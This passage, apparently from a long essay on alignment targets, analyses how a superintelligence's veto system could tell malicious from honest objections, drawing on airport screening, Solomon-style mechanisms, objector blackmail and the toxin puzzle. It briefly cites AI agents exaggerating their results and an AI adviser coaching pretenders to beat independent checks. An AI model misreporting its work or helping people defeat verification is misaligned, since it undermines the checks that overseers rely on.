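Another option is to use several checks, so that a pretender has to pass them all. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, calculates the effect for AI agents that might exaggerate their results. If the checks are independent and any one of them can expose a false claim, the share of false claims that pass is the product of the shares that each check misses. Four checks that each catch half of false claims would together let through 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or 6.25 percent.

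The errors against honest people add up too. The table assumes that each check also wrongly flags one honest veto in ten.

| Number of independent checks | False claims that pass | Honest vetoes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 19% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 27% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 34% |

The designers can reduce this problem by rejecting a veto only when at least two of the four checks flag it. The filter then catches 69 percent of false claims and rejects 5 percent of honest vetoes, and both rates are better than those of a single check.

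Several checks would also help with the limit on penalties. The two-cake penalty in the cake example deters a pretender only if the filter catches about 82 percent of liars. Three independent checks that each catch half of the liars would together catch 87.5 percent.

All these figures assume that the checks are independent. Suppose one liar in five is so well prepared that he beats every check, and each check still catches half of all liars overall. Four checks then miss about 22 percent of false claims, not 6.25 percent, and the catch rate of 78 percent is too low for the two-cake penalty to work. This would happen if an AI adviser coached a pretender for all four checks, or if all four relied on how convincing he sounds. Checks are more likely to be independent if they draw on different sources, such as financial records, old correspondence and witnesses who don't know one another.

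### A secret checklist at American airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, used a secret checklist of signs of stress, fear or deception. Its officers pulled aside passengers who showed enough of these signs. By 2013 the programme had 3,000 officers at more than 170 airports and cost about $200 million a year, according to Government Executive's *TSA's Behavior Detection Procedure Is Not a Good Way to Spot Terrorists* (2013).

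That November, the US Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), advised limiting the programme's funds. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) drew on four reviews, covering more than 400 studies from 60 years, which showed that people detect deception from behaviour no better, or only slightly better, than chance. Techdirt's *TSA's $1 Billion 'Behavioral Detection' Program Only Slightly More Accurate Than A Coin Flip* (2013) quotes the audit's figure for their accuracy, 54 percent. A 2011 government study had found the programme better than random selection at identifying high-risk passengers, but GAO concluded that flaws in the study's methods limited its usefulness. GAO also found that officers' referral rates varied, which raised further doubts about the checklist.

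An accuracy of 54 percent would be far too low for screening vetoes. If one veto in ten is malicious and the filter judges 54 percent of each kind correctly, then out of every hundred vetoes it rejects about 5 malicious ones and 41 honest ones, or nearly eight honest vetoes for each malicious one.

In March 2015 the news site The Intercept published the TSA's leaked checklist, which gave passengers points for signs such as exaggerated yawning, throat clearing and whistling. Someone planning an attack could read the list and suppress most of these signs, though no public evidence shows whether anyone did. A tired or nervous traveller who had never seen the list would not know to suppress them. The leak also let outsiders judge the signs. In 2017 GAO reviewed the 36 indicators that the TSA was then using and reported that the agency had no valid evidence for 28 of them. By then the TSA had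 moved its specialist officers into ordinary screening work, though it is not clear that the leak caused this.

The checklist was a poor test before the leak, so the leak could not have made it much less accurate. Secrecy had kept outsiders from examining the individual signs for about eight years, and the TSA had spent roughly $900 million on the program by late 2013, according to GAO. A secret veto filter could have the same problem, and its mistakes would be harder to notice, because no later event shows that a rejected objector was sincere.

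### How decisions on vetoes would reveal the criteria

A veto filter's criteria would be hard to keep secret because its decisions have visible results. If only one person vetoes an action and the action still goes ahead, everyone knows the filter rejected the veto. If several people veto the same action and it is blocked, outsiders learn only that at least one veto stood. Extortionists could avoid this ambiguity by testing each reason on a different action.

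Extortionists would learn secret criteria fastest by working together. Suppose the filter secretly accepts four out of twenty plausible reasons. One extortionist who picks a reason at random has a 20 percent chance of success. Ten who each try a different reason have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one that works, which they can then share or sell. An honest objector has only their real reason to offer. If it fails, they may never learn that adding another fact would have made it acceptable. In Ghalme and colleagues' simulations too, secrecy did the most harm to applicants with few connections.

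A coalition also has an advantage because one upheld veto is enough to block an action. If twenty extortionists each have an independent 6.25 percent chance of passing all four checks, at least one of them succeeds 72 percent of the time. A filter that stops most individuals can therefore fail against a group, even if its criteria are secret.

The designers could publish the grounds on which they uphold vetoes and the kinds of evidence that count, but not which claims they will investigate. Tax authorities similarly publish the tax code but not how they choose whom to audit. This mostly avoids judging people by criteria they can't see. Honest objectors would know what evidence to bring, while pretenders would have to prepare for every possible check. The designers could choose some of the claims at random so that coalitions can't predict those choices from past investigations. But random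 investigations deter only lies that an investigator could expose, which rarely include lies about motive.

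## Can the rules make a false veto unprofitable without judging motives?

Investigators rarely catch lies about motive, but designers may not need to catch them if lying gains the veto-holder nothing. The pretender in the cake example vetoes an equal split because he hopes for nine extra cakes. If no veto could bring him those cakes, he would have no reason to cast one. Publishing such a rule would even help, because he would learn that he had nothing to gain. These rules work well against extortionists in theory and work passably in the law, but they do little about spite and can prevent deals that would have benefited everyone.

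### Solomon's problem

The biblical King Solomon had to decide which of two women was a baby's mother, so he proposed cutting the baby in half. One woman agreed. The other offered to give up the baby, and Solomon ruled that it was hers. His test depended on secrecy, since a false mother who knew what he was looking for would have made the same offer.

In 1989 the economists Jacob Glazer and Ching-to Albert Ma designed a procedure for two claimants that works even though both know the rules. *Splitting the Baby in Two* (Ponti, 2000) describes the procedure. Solomon doesn't know which woman is the true mother, but he knows a price that lies between the child's value to her and its value to the other woman. Suppose these values are 100 and 40, the price is 70, and there is a fine of 5.

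1. The first woman says "mine" or "hers". If she says "hers", the second woman gets the child and nobody pays.
2. If the first says "mine", the second answers. If she says "hers", the first woman gets the child and nobody pays. If she also says "mine", she gets the child but pays 70, and the first woman pays the fine.

If the false mother speaks second, claiming the child would cost her 70, but the child is worth only 40 to her, so she says "hers". The true mother foresees this and can safely say "mine". If the true mother speaks second, she would pay 70 because the child is worth 100 to her. The false mother foresees this and says "hers" to avoid the fine. Either way, the true mother gets the child, nobody pays, and Solomon doesn't have to judge who is sincere.

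The procedure relies on each woman trusting the other to act in her own interest. If the true mother speaks first and fears that the false one will claim the child whatever it costs, she may give it up to avoid the fine. Ponti showed that such a threat can survive among people who learn gradually from experience, if enough of them carry it out early. Ponti also cites laboratory experiments in which two related procedures failed because participants responded in ways the theory did not predict.

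Ponti's own solution drops the fine. If both women claim the child, a lottery picks one of them to take it and pay 70. The true mother should then always claim, because the child is worth more than 70 to her. The false mother only has to realise this to see that claiming would just give her a chance of paying 70 for a child she values at less.

The procedure has further problems with larger groups. Glazer and Ma sketched a version for three or more claimants, in which everyone except the first in line names an amount and the smallest becomes the charge for starting a dispute. If anyone names zero, the first in line gets the prize. Bag and Sabourian (2004), in *Distributing Awards Efficiently*, pointed out that if two people both name zero, neither can change the result alone, so the prize can stay with the person who values it least. They repaired the procedure, but it still assumes that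 all the claimants know one another's valuations, which millions of veto-holders would not.

Applying the procedure to vetoes raises a more basic problem. Solomon's price works because the child is worth more to the true mother than to the false one. But as with a filing fee, a price that deters a pretender with nine cakes to gain from a veto also deters an honest objector with two to lose. The designers would have to reduce the pretender's gain before a price could deter only the pretender.

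### A claimant who acts from spite

The false mother in the Bible doesn't seem to have wanted the child much, since she would rather the baby die than go to the true mother. Guha (2014), in *Reinterpreting King Solomon's Problem*, therefore models her as a claimant who gains nothing from having the child but enjoys depriving the true mother of it. An auction can then give the child to the wrong woman. If the child is worth 10 to the true mother and depriving her is worth 18 to the false mother, the false mother bids 18 and wins.

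Guha's remedy is to have both women decide at the same time whether to claim the child. A sole claimant gets the child and pays nothing, but if both claim, the judge keeps the child and fines each woman more than the spite is worth. If the spite is worth 18 and the fine is 19, the spiteful woman ends up with 18 − 19 = −1 when both claim. She gets zero by giving way, so she gives way. The judge needs to know only an upper limit on what the spite could be worth to her, not which woman is spiteful.

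This would be hard to apply to vetoes. The real fanatic has the equivalent of 18 cakes at stake, while Davidad's guarantee caps the penalty at two. Guha also assumes that only one claimant deserves the prize. When a valley's residents veto a reservoir that towns need for water, both sides may have honest claims, and a fine for conflicting claims would silence whichever side had less at stake. The fine would also work less well if the spiteful woman enjoyed seeing her rival pay it.

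A later paper, *Testing for Malice* (Guha, 2017), proposes a game that identifies spiteful people by their choices. Two people claim a prize in turn, and if both say "mine", the experimenter keeps it and charges each a tiny fee. A second speaker without spite gives way to avoid the fee, whereas a spiteful one pays it to keep the prize from the other person. The experimenter then repeats the game with the order reversed. If the same person wins both times, that person is spiteful, and if whoever speaks first wins each time, neither is.

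The test works as an experiment because the participants don't know during the first round that there will be a second. If a filter's designers published the test and used the result to decide who could veto, a spiteful person could pass by giving way.

### Banning side payments in the cake example

The simplest way to reduce a pretender's gain is to ban side payments, which doesn't require asking him why he objected. Suppose the AI offers an equal split, which anyone may veto, and makes no second offer. A pretender gets two cakes if he lets the split through and nothing if he blocks it, so he stops pretending.

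The real fanatic still vetoes, because he prefers no cakes to an equal split, and all ten people go without. Everyone would have been better off under the old bargain, which gave him eleven cakes and each of the others one. The ban therefore removes the reward for pretending to be a fanatic, but it leaves everyone with nothing whenever the fanatic is real.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how common real fanatics are and how many people hold a veto. If each of *n* people is independently a fanatic with probability *r*, the probability that nobody vetoes the equal split is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

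| Share of people who would veto from spite | Chance that a plan survives 10 veto-holders | Chance that it survives 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 0.004% |
| 16 in 100 | 17% | practically none |

For ten people, the ban looks attractive. Without it, ten ordinary people who decided separately whether to pretend got any cake only about once in a hundred times. With it, they share the cakes nine times in ten, even if one person in a hundred is a fanatic. But if all eight billion people on Earth held a veto, a plan would have an even chance of surviving only if each person's chance of blocking it were below about one in 11 billion. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues more generally that anything a powerful AI does, including nothing, will leave someone in a large population worse off, so a rule that allows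 only Pareto improvements allows no action.

Experiments suggest that spite is not especially rare. Guha cites one in which about half of the participants opposed changes that would have helped others without making themselves worse off. In another, two-thirds paid to destroy other people's money, and in a third experiment, between 10 and 25 percent destroyed it for no economic gain. The sums were small, and a student who destroys a stranger's few dollars might never block a cure for cancer. But if everyone on Earth held a veto, a payment ban would not make the system workable, even if only one in ten thousand of these people acted the same way on serious matters.

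### Why payments don't rescue agreement in large groups

In large groups, letting the people who gain from a plan compensate those who lose mostly fails when everyone must agree and only each person knows what the decision is worth to them. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that under these conditions, if people's values are independent of one another, the chance that a worthwhile plan goes ahead falls towards zero as the group grows.

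In one example, a proposed factory would earn its owner 5 units of profit per nearby resident. Each resident is equally likely to suffer harm worth 8 or no harm. Every resident can veto the factory, and the owner can pay for consent but can't tell who would be harmed.

Let *H* be the chance that the factory goes ahead if a particular resident claims to be harmed, and *L* the chance if that resident claims not to be. A resident who would be harmed will veto unless they receive at least 8*H* on average. An unharmed resident could make the same claim, so the owner must also pay them at least 8*H* to tell the truth. The factory earns an average of 5 × (*L* + *H*)/2 per resident, which covers these payments only if *L* is at least 2.2 times *H*, so one resident's claim of harm must cut the factory's chances by more than half.

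With two residents, the owner can arrange this. Under the best rule, the factory goes ahead whenever neither resident claims harm, five times in six when one does, and never when both do. Overall, it goes ahead in two cases out of three, though it would be worthwhile in three out of four. With a hundred residents, a single claim seldom makes that much difference. Under the best rule, the factory then goes ahead only if no more than about 32 of them claim harm, which happens roughly once in 5,000 cases, though it would be worthwhile more than 99 percent of the time.

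Banning payments would make agreement even rarer, since a single harmed resident would then block the factory. But in a large group the ban would prevent few deals, because people could seldom have reached them even with payments. For two residents, the ban lowers the chance of building from two in three to one in four. For a hundred, the chance falls from one in 5,000 to practically zero.

The same difficulty arises under stricter conditions in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (Kambhampati, 2026), which studies a firm that guards against the worst case and must make truth-telling best for each person whatever the others say. Suppose a public project is worth 1 unit to each person who wants it and nothing to the rest, and costs half a unit per person, so it is worth building if more than half the people want it. When 90 out of 100 people want it, a firm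 following its best rule builds it less than once in a thousand times.

In the model in Xi and Xie's *Strength in Numbers* (2021), a procedure can approach the ideal result if the project's total cost grows more slowly than the square root of the population. If the cost grows faster, the chance of building falls to zero, because a population a hundred times larger can be made to contribute only about ten times as much. Nobody in the model dislikes the project itself, so for vetoes the result is encouraging only for plans that harm a few people slightly and leave everyone else visibly better off. Xi and Xie also note an exception to the pessimistic result. If people's values are correlated and the designer knows exactly how, the designer can check some people's reports against those of others.

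### Class-action objectors in the United States

American courts have tried something close to a payment ban. In a class action, one lawsuit covers many people with the same complaint, and a judge must approve any settlement. A class member who thinks the settlement is unfair can object and then appeal. An appeal delays the money for everyone, including the lawyers who brought the case, so those lawyers had a reason to pay objectors to drop their appeals. Some people made a business of objecting to get these payments.

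Court rules already required a judge's permission to withdraw an objection, but objectors could get round this by appealing and then taking payment to drop the appeal. In 2012, the law professor Brian Fitzpatrick and two colleagues asked the committee for the federal appeal rules to prohibit such payments. As Fitzpatrick (2020) explains in *Objector Blackmail Update*, a ban would be the best way to tell blackmailers from other objectors. Objectors who only want a payment would have no reason to appeal, but those who want a fairer settlement could still win one.

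The rule that took effect on December 1, 2018 was weaker because it allows payments if the trial judge approves them. California Attorney's Fees' *Class Action* notes that the rule also covers payments to an objector's lawyer and deals made after an appeal has begun, which closed the earlier gap. The rule-makers did not adopt a proposal to make objectors post a bond before appealing. Such a bond would have deterred honest objectors with little money as well as blackmailers.

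Fitzpatrick found only six rulings on such payments in the first sixteen months, four approving them and two refusing. He concluded that judges might lack the courage to refuse blackmailers. Steinman and Cabraser (2020), in *What is a Fair Price for Objector Blackmail*, argued instead that the rule had already thwarted some improper objectors and brought the practice into the open. Fitzpatrick had campaigned for a full ban, and Cabraser is a prominent class-action lawyer, one of the group that used to pay the objectors.

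Six rulings can't show whether the rule works, because if it does, most blackmailers never file an objection and no judge sees a request to pay them. The few requests that do reach a judge come from people who expect approval, so a high approval rate is compatible with either view. To judge the rule, one would have to compare how many objectors filed and then dropped appeals before 2018 with how many did so afterward.

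Requiring approval also brings motives back into the decision. A full ban would require a court to establish only whether money changed hands, but the 2018 rule requires the judge to decide whether the objector deserves the payment, perhaps because the objection improved the settlement or cost a lot to prepare. An objector's lawyer can adapt by winning some minor change and asking for a fee in return. Courts have other remedies, though. According to Upchurch Watson White & Max's *Class Action Objectors Under Renewed Scrutiny from Bench and Bar*, a federal appeals court ordered objectors to hand over payments it considered unfair.

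### German shareholders who sued to be paid

A similar trade developed under German company law. Anyone with even one share could sue to annul a shareholder resolution. A pending suit kept mergers and some other measures out of the commercial register, so they could not take effect. Companies in a hurry paid the plaintiffs to settle, and a small group of plaintiffs, known as "predatory shareholders", sued repeatedly.

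German courts first tried to judge motives. In 1989, the Federal Court of Justice held that a suit was an abuse if the plaintiff brought it to extract a benefit he had no claim to. That purpose was hard to prove, particularly when the plaintiff let the company make the first offer. The law also forbade companies to pay shareholders for dropping a suit, but the money could go through the plaintiff's lawyer, whose fee rose when the two sides put an inflated value on the settlement.

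Parliament then reduced what a suit could achieve. In 1995 it introduced a release procedure that lets a court allow a merger to take effect while the suit continues, and in 2005 it extended the procedure to capital increases and some other measures. The 2005 reform also required listed companies to publish their settlements, including side agreements, and let shareholders challenge most resolutions only if they had bought their shares before the company announced the agenda. But Theodor Baums and colleagues found in a 2007 study that professional plaintiffs were still very active.

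Another reform in 2009 sent release cases straight to a higher regional court, with no further appeal, and set a minimum holding. The court now grants release if the plaintiff can't show shares with a nominal value of at least 1,000 euros. It also grants release if delay would hurt the company and its other shareholders more than completion would hurt the plaintiff, unless the breach of the law is especially serious. Once the change is in the register it stays there, and a plaintiff who later wins the suit gets only damages. Walter Bayer and colleagues found that suits became much rarer after this reform. Companies were also attempting fewer mergers during the financial crisis, so the reform may not be the only cause, and a count of suits doesn't show how many of those no longer filed would have been honest.

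None of these tests depends on why the shareholder sued. The minimum holding is a small obstacle for a professional, who can buy the shares. Release does more because it takes away the power to hold up the merger, which companies had been paying plaintiffs to give up. The plaintiffs could still challenge resolutions that the procedure doesn't cover, such as elections to the supervisory board, but few companies would pay much to end such a dispute quickly.

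A superintelligence's designers could copy this by letting a tribunal release a blocked action and compensate the objector, but the objector's loss is hard to measure. In the cake example, an equal split gives the nine ordinary people 18 cakes between them, and the fanatic counts his own loss as 16, so the tribunal would allow the split. If he claims to mind each of the others' cakes three times as much, his loss becomes 52 and his veto stands. The tribunal couldn't check his claim the way German judges can check share prices, because there is no record of how much a person minds. Release also removes part of the protection a veto was supposed to provide, because an honest objector who loses a sacred river gets damages for something that money may not replace.

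### Limits on what a veto may be about

Designers could instead restrict what people may veto, for example by limiting each person to actions that directly affect them. If forty households in a valley can veto a reservoir there, and one household in a hundred would block it out of spite, the plan has about a two-in-three chance of going ahead. That is much better than its chances if everyone on Earth had a veto. But people far away who hold the river sacred would have no say, and a resident could still use the veto to demand payment.

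Thomas Cederborg has suggested a limit on the content of preferences. If a preference is about a person, say Steve, the AI should take it into account only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of it. The limit is meant to counter the advantage that bargaining gives people who want to harm others. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that allowing only Pareto improvements removes this advantage, but the cake example shows that some of it remains.

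| Cakes the fanatic subtracts for each cake that others get | His share under Davidad's bargaining rule | Share of each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| ½ | 8 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 15.5 | 0.5 |

The more a fanatic minds, the more he gets, so a pretender has a reason to imitate the most extreme fanatic he can.

Cederborg's rule would break this link. The fanatic's wish that the others go without cake is about them, shows no concern for their well-being, and would not win their approval. The AI would therefore ignore that wish and count only his liking for cake, which makes an equal split an improvement for him too. He would keep his veto, and an honest objector who fears for her own home or her neighbour's health would keep her full influence.

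A malicious person who knows the rule can still redescribe his grievance. He can make it about himself, as the pretender did when he complained about the noise of nine neighbours eating. He can present it as concern for the neighbours, by warning that so much cake will ruin their health. Or he can leave people out and say that baking on this scale violates a principle. Cederborg, discussing fanatics who want heretics punished, observes that they would regard an AI that let heretics off as unethical and would not want it to decide the world's future. A fanatic could submit that as a preference about the AI, without mentioning the heretics.

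Some people would do this in good faith. Cederborg imagines two animal rights activists whom nobody could tell apart in conversation because they say the same things. One opposes all suffering, while the other really wants people to have the correct morality and would want them punished if they refused it. The second may not know this about himself until everyone has heard the arguments and most still choose to eat meat. A content rule that relies on stated preferences would therefore treat the two activists alike.

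The second half of Cederborg's rule is harder to evade, because Steve's approval doesn't depend on what the objector says. If the warning about cake and health is sincere, the neighbours might thank the objector for it. If they would rather have the cake, a designer could treat the warning as an objection about the neighbours, which they reject. But then sincere worry about someone who disagrees would no longer count, and the first half of the rule was meant to protect that kind of concern. The approval test also doesn't apply to objections that the fanatic has recast as being about himself, a principle or the AI.

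### Hidden payments and other rewards

A payment ban has one clear advantage over a test of sincerity, because a payment may leave traces in bank records or messages that investigators can look for. But both parties want to hide the payment, and neither will complain, since the person who pays gets the reservoir and the person who withdraws gets the money. They can disguise the payment as a job for a cousin, a high price for a worthless field or, as in Germany, a lawyer's fee.

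Designers could make vetoes final, so that nobody can sell a withdrawal. An extortionist would then have to collect before vetoing, by threatening to veto. In the cake example this is an empty threat, much like the false mother's, because he would lose his own two cakes by carrying it out. If he holds vetoes over many plans, however, he might carry out the threat once to make the next ones believable. He comes out ahead if losing two cakes makes even one later threat bring him nine. Final vetoes would also prevent honest people from withdrawing an objection after learning that they had misunderstood the plan.

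Some veto-holders would profit even if nobody paid them to withdraw. Guha gives the example of firms that take out patents mainly to keep a rival from developing a product. The owner of the only other site for a reservoir would similarly profit from vetoing the proposed one, and so would an investor who had bet against the company building it. A ban on payments for withdrawal wouldn't deter either, since neither intends to withdraw. The designers could require veto-holders to disclose such interests, but some honest objectors would have them too.

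The hardest reward to ban is influence over the plan itself. The fanatic's eleven cakes were part of the AI's proposal, not a side payment. The ban worked in the cake example only because the AI made a single offer. An AI that revised its plan after each veto until nobody blocked it would soon offer eleven cakes to whoever objected most stubbornly. An AI good at predicting vetoes would include the extra cakes in its first draft, and the pretender would get them without casting a veto. So a ban would have to restrict how the AI plans as well as what people pay one another.

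Some revisions should be allowed, because moving the reservoir to another valley is often the right answer to an honest veto. The designers could allow changes that remove the harm an objector describes but not ones that compensate for it with something else. The pretender who complained of his neighbours' noise would then get a quieter room and no extra cakes. A quieter room is worth a great deal to someone who suffers from the noise and almost nothing to someone who made it up, so the AI doesn't have to decide whether the complaint is sincere. The rule works only for harms that have a specific remedy. A pretender who has read it would choose a complaint whose only remedy is the thing he wants, for example by claiming that his health requires eleven cakes.

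## Would reading people's minds identify the malicious vetoes?

A filter that could detect what people really want would catch the pretender who claims that his health requires eleven cakes. Suppose a superintelligence could model each person well enough to predict whether they would still veto if nobody could ever pay them. The designers would no longer have to rely on stated reasons, records or witnesses, and most ordinary lies would stop working. But even a very accurate filter would reject many honest vetoes, and some people would acquire the motives it accepts. It also wouldn't stop people who were already spiteful, since they really would veto for nothing.

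### How accurate would the test have to be?

Wapner (2024) put the accuracy of lie detection, including polygraphs, brain imaging and voice analysis, at 70 to 80 percent for both true statements and lies, but warned that the examiner's skill makes accuracy hard to measure. That is just short of the roughly 82 percent a filter needs for a two-cake penalty to deter the pretender. A superintelligence might do far better, but it would have the harder job of predicting what someone would do if nobody could pay them. A lie detector only has to establish whether people believe what they say, and they can be wrong about what they would do. Nobody could check the AI's prediction.

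Honest vetoes probably far outnumber malicious ones, so even a small error rate is a serious problem. If 1 percent of a million vetoes are malicious, a test that is right 99 percent of the time about both kinds rejects 9,900 of the 10,000 malicious ones. It also rejects 1 percent of the 990,000 honest ones, which is another 9,900. Half of the vetoes it rejects are therefore honest.

| Accuracy for both kinds of veto | Malicious vetoes flagged | Honest vetoes flagged | Malicious vetoes missed |
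|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 7,500 | 247,500 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 1 |

The more malicious veto-holders the test deters, the larger the share of flagged people who are innocent. If the 99 percent test deters nine in ten of them, about 1,000 malicious vetoes remain in a million. The test then flags 990 of those and 9,990 honest ones, so about ten of every eleven people flagged are innocent. Running the test again would help only if it made different mistakes the second time, and it might make the same mistake every time about someone whose mind works in an unusual way.

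### Can a pretender simply decide to mean it?

If lying fails, the pretender can try to make his claim true by resolving to veto the equal split whether or not anyone pays him. A thought experiment in *The Toxin Puzzle*, by the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1983), suggests that this is harder than it sounds. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon that causes a day of pain. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the money arrives in the morning. The person is then free to change their mind and not drink the toxin.

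It looks like easy money. But Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka’s Toxin Puzzle*, sets out Kavka's argument that the person can't win it:

1. By the afternoon, the person will already have won or lost the money, so drinking will bring only pain.
2. The person knows this at midnight.
3. People can't intend to do something that they believe they will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
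4. So the person can't form the intention, and the scanner will find none.

The pretender is in much the same position. Vetoing an equal split is like drinking the toxin, because he would lose his own two cakes and gain nothing, and the nine extra cakes are like the million dollars. He can tell himself that he would veto, but he knows that when he had to choose, he would rather have two cakes than none. An accurate model of his mind would predict that he would accept the split.

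Some philosophers think the person can win the money. David Gauthier argued that drinking the toxin is rational as part of a plan, since someone who forms the intention and carries it out gets a million dollars and a day of pain, which is better than getting neither. If Gauthier is right, a pretender could rationally stick to his resolution, and could therefore form it. The disagreement is over whether a good reason for forming an intention is also a reason for acting on it. Levy thinks it isn't, because by the afternoon drinking does nothing to win the money. On this view, an intention can be rational even though carrying it out would be irrational.

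A filter's results depend more on what people would actually do than on what would be rational. In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele (1992) tried to construct an agent who could win the money. A later paper, *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, accepts that ordinary people can't form the intention but that extraordinary ones, such as Mele's character Ted, can. If some people are stubborn enough to carry out a resolution after it has stopped being useful, a mind-reading filter would uphold their vetoes and reject the vetoes of others who wanted the payment just as much.

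People can pass a poor scanner without a real intention. If it catches 80 percent of lies, someone who falsely claims to intend to drink the toxin has a one-in-five chance of winning a million dollars without drinking it. As scanners improve, lying pays less, and a pretender has more reason to change himself so that he really does intend to drink it.

### Making the threat real

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people gain by limiting their own freedom. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) credits him with pointing out that someone who makes threats may be better off with fewer options, less information or a less rational mind.

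The pretender could use a deposit to turn his empty threat into a real one. Suppose he gives a third party something worth three cakes, which the third party will keep if he ever lets an equal split through. Accepting the split would now leave him with 2 − 3 = −1, which is worse than the nothing he gets by blocking it, so he really would veto it. If the others give in and offer him eleven cakes, he gets his deposit back.

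He might also pass the counterfactual test. If the AI imagines that payments became impossible after he made the deposit, it will correctly predict that he would still veto. To catch him, it has to imagine a world in which payments were never possible, so he had no reason to make a deposit. The designers therefore have to specify how far back the imagined world departs from the real one. They could also declare such contracts void, but he could bind himself in other ways, such as by changing his values.

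Kavka's 1978 paper describes a case of this kind, in which a nation can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, although retaliation would kill millions of innocent people. Leaders who are both rational and good can't form that intention, because they know they would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. But they can start a process that will change their values, such as a re-education programme. Kavka compares this to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college and hopes that the other students' habits will "rub off".

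A pretender could join a sect that despises his neighbours, drop the friends who might change his mind, and ask an AI adviser to plan his reading to make him more resentful. If the filter accepts vetoes based on principle but not on resentment, he could spend his time with people who believe that the river is sacred until he believes it too. He could then truthfully say that he would veto even if he gained nothing by it.

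Such a change is a gamble. If the others accommodate the new fanatic, he gains nine cakes. If they refuse, he vetoes the equal split and loses two. By his original values, the gamble is worthwhile if the chance that they accommodate him is more than 2 in 11, or about 18 percent, ignoring the effort of converting himself and the unpleasantness of living as a fanatic.

One objection is that people can't easily change their values on purpose, so most pretenders would do better to bluff. Kavka answers that a person can try to change and plan to bluff if that fails. Kavka also expects few real cases in which a defender needs a sincere intention to do wrong, because bluffing usually works. A filter that reads minds would make such cases common, since it would detect every bluff. How many people would then succeed in changing themselves is an empirical question.

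People who already have a grudge only have to keep it. Kavka argues that it can be wrong for partly corrupt leaders to reform themselves, because they would lose the intention that deters an attack. Similarly, a veto-holder who was starting to forgive his neighbours would lose his bargaining power if he forgave them completely.

Finally, the extortionist can rely on someone else's sincere veto. Kavka notes that strategists make threats believable by giving control of them to people known to be eager to punish, or to machines programmed to retaliate. If the rules allowed it, an extortionist could transfer his veto to a real fanatic or have an AI agent cast it under fixed instructions. The designers could prevent both by requiring people to cast their own vetoes, but he could still look for other veto-holders who would sincerely use theirs. If one person in ten thousand would object to the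 reservoir on principle, there are about 800,000 such people in the world, and most of them have never heard of it. He can demand payment for not telling them. If he did tell them, a filter that examined their vetoes would find only honest objections.

### Why visible values are worth having

Economists have studied a slower version of this problem, in which values spread because the people who hold them prosper. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) models people who act on their preferences but whose success depends on their material payoffs. The preferences of successful people then become more common through inheritance, education or imitation.

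A preference that departs from material self-interest affects its holder's payoff in two ways. It makes the holder choose actions that aren't materially the best, but if the departure is slight, this hardly reduces the payoff. It also changes how other people behave towards the holder, which can raise the payoff by much more (nine cakes, in the cake example).

One of Heifetz and colleagues' examples concerns spite. Each of two people chooses an effort *x*, and the first receives

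(*α* − *bx*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>)*x*<sub>1</sub>,

where *α* is the basic return on effort and a positive *b* means that each person's effort harms the other. People also care about the other's payoff, with a weight *τ* that is positive for altruism and negative for spite. For moderate values of *b*, the population converges to *τ* = −*b*/(2 + *b*). If *b* is 0.2, *τ* is −1/11, so people would give up one dollar to cost the other person more than eleven. If *b* is −0.2, so that effort helps the other person, they become mildly altruistic instead, with a weight of 1/9.

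These results assume that people respond to one another's actual preferences. Heifetz and colleagues relax this assumption in an example about optimism, in which people who overestimate *α* act more aggressively and others adjust in ways that benefit the optimists. With *b* at 0.5, people end up overestimating *α* by 5.3 percent if others can always see their preferences, by 2.6 percent if others can see them half the time, and not at all if others never can. The same logic should also apply to a grudge, which may benefit its holder if a superintelligence detects it and bargains with them, but not if nobody can detect it.

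The pattern seems to be general. The companion paper *What to Maximize If You Must* shows that in almost every game, a person benefits from some degree of almost any distortion of their preferences, because of how others respond. Alger and Weibull (2019), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, likewise conclude that evolution undermines pure self-interest in virtually all games when people know one another's preferences.

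Visible preferences don't always favour spite, however. According to Heifetz and colleagues, the economists Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed that when people can see one another's preferences, an outcome has to be efficient to be stable, so a population that wasted its cakes on feuds would not be stable. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome only has to be a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do materially better by changing their own behaviour alone. The result for visible preferences is somewhat reassuring about the long run, but selection works on whole populations over time, and a single fanatic can still block a plan in the meantime.

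*Recent Developments in Evolution* describes observable preferences as a form of commitment. One weakness of relying on them is that people might fake them. Someone who seemed spiteful but gave in when it mattered would get the fanatic's concessions without ever losing his own cakes. Heifetz and colleagues point out that if anyone could signal a disposition without giving anything up, others would ignore the signal. This normally limits what a real fanatic can demand, because his neighbours may suspect that he is bluffing. An accurate mind-reading filter would remove that doubt, because once it had upheld his veto, everyone would know that he meant it.

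### Should only earlier values count?

The designers could reply that the filter should count only values people held before the veto rule was announced, so that nobody could gain by acquiring a value afterwards. German company law sets a similar cut-off for when shareholders who sue must have acquired their shares.

A cut-off date is harder to apply to values than to share purchases, because a value may develop over years and people can see a rule coming. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 post about negotiations between AI systems, the parties can commit themselves before the bargaining starts, for example by changing their own values or by delegating to a successor with different goals. People who expected a veto rule could do the same. Davidad published his proposal in 2023, so anyone who took it seriously has had years to prepare. The designers could set the cut-off before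 the idea became public, but the superintelligence would then have to reconstruct what people valued years ago, which is harder than modelling what they value now.

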